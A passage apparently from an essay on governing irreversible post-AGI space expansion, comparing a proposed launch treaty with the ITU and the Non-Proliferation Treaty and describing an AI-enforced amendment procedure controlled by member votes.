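For an irreversible decision, the second rule looks better, because waiting two or three centuries unnecessarily would put very few galaxies out of reach. The figures depend on the members not repeating the same error from one review to the next.

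A dominant power could bind itself to a similar procedure, but it would probably choose the reviewers and could ignore their decision unless its own machines stopped it. It may also become less trustworthy. *How to make the future better* warns that even democratic countries could turn autocratic once they no longer need people's labour for their economies or armies, and recommends a multilateral project to develop AGI. A democracy could write a constitution in good faith, but later rulers who would never have signed it might easily amend it.

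International bodies can last a long time if they keep revising their rules. Twenty countries founded what is now the International Telecommunication Union in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. It has survived two world wars and expanded to cover radio and satellites. But a country that left would find it harder to communicate with the others, so members have a reason to stay. A launch treaty would be more like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows a country to withdraw with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

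A launch body would therefore have to make leaving harder than changing the rules. Its members could build their interceptors to enforce the ban against any country that withdrew, and to apply a new rule only after the required votes. The AI would then preserve the amendment procedure and let the members decide when to end the wait. They would also need to protect the procedure against amendments that would abolish it, because a temporary majority could otherwise prevent any later change.
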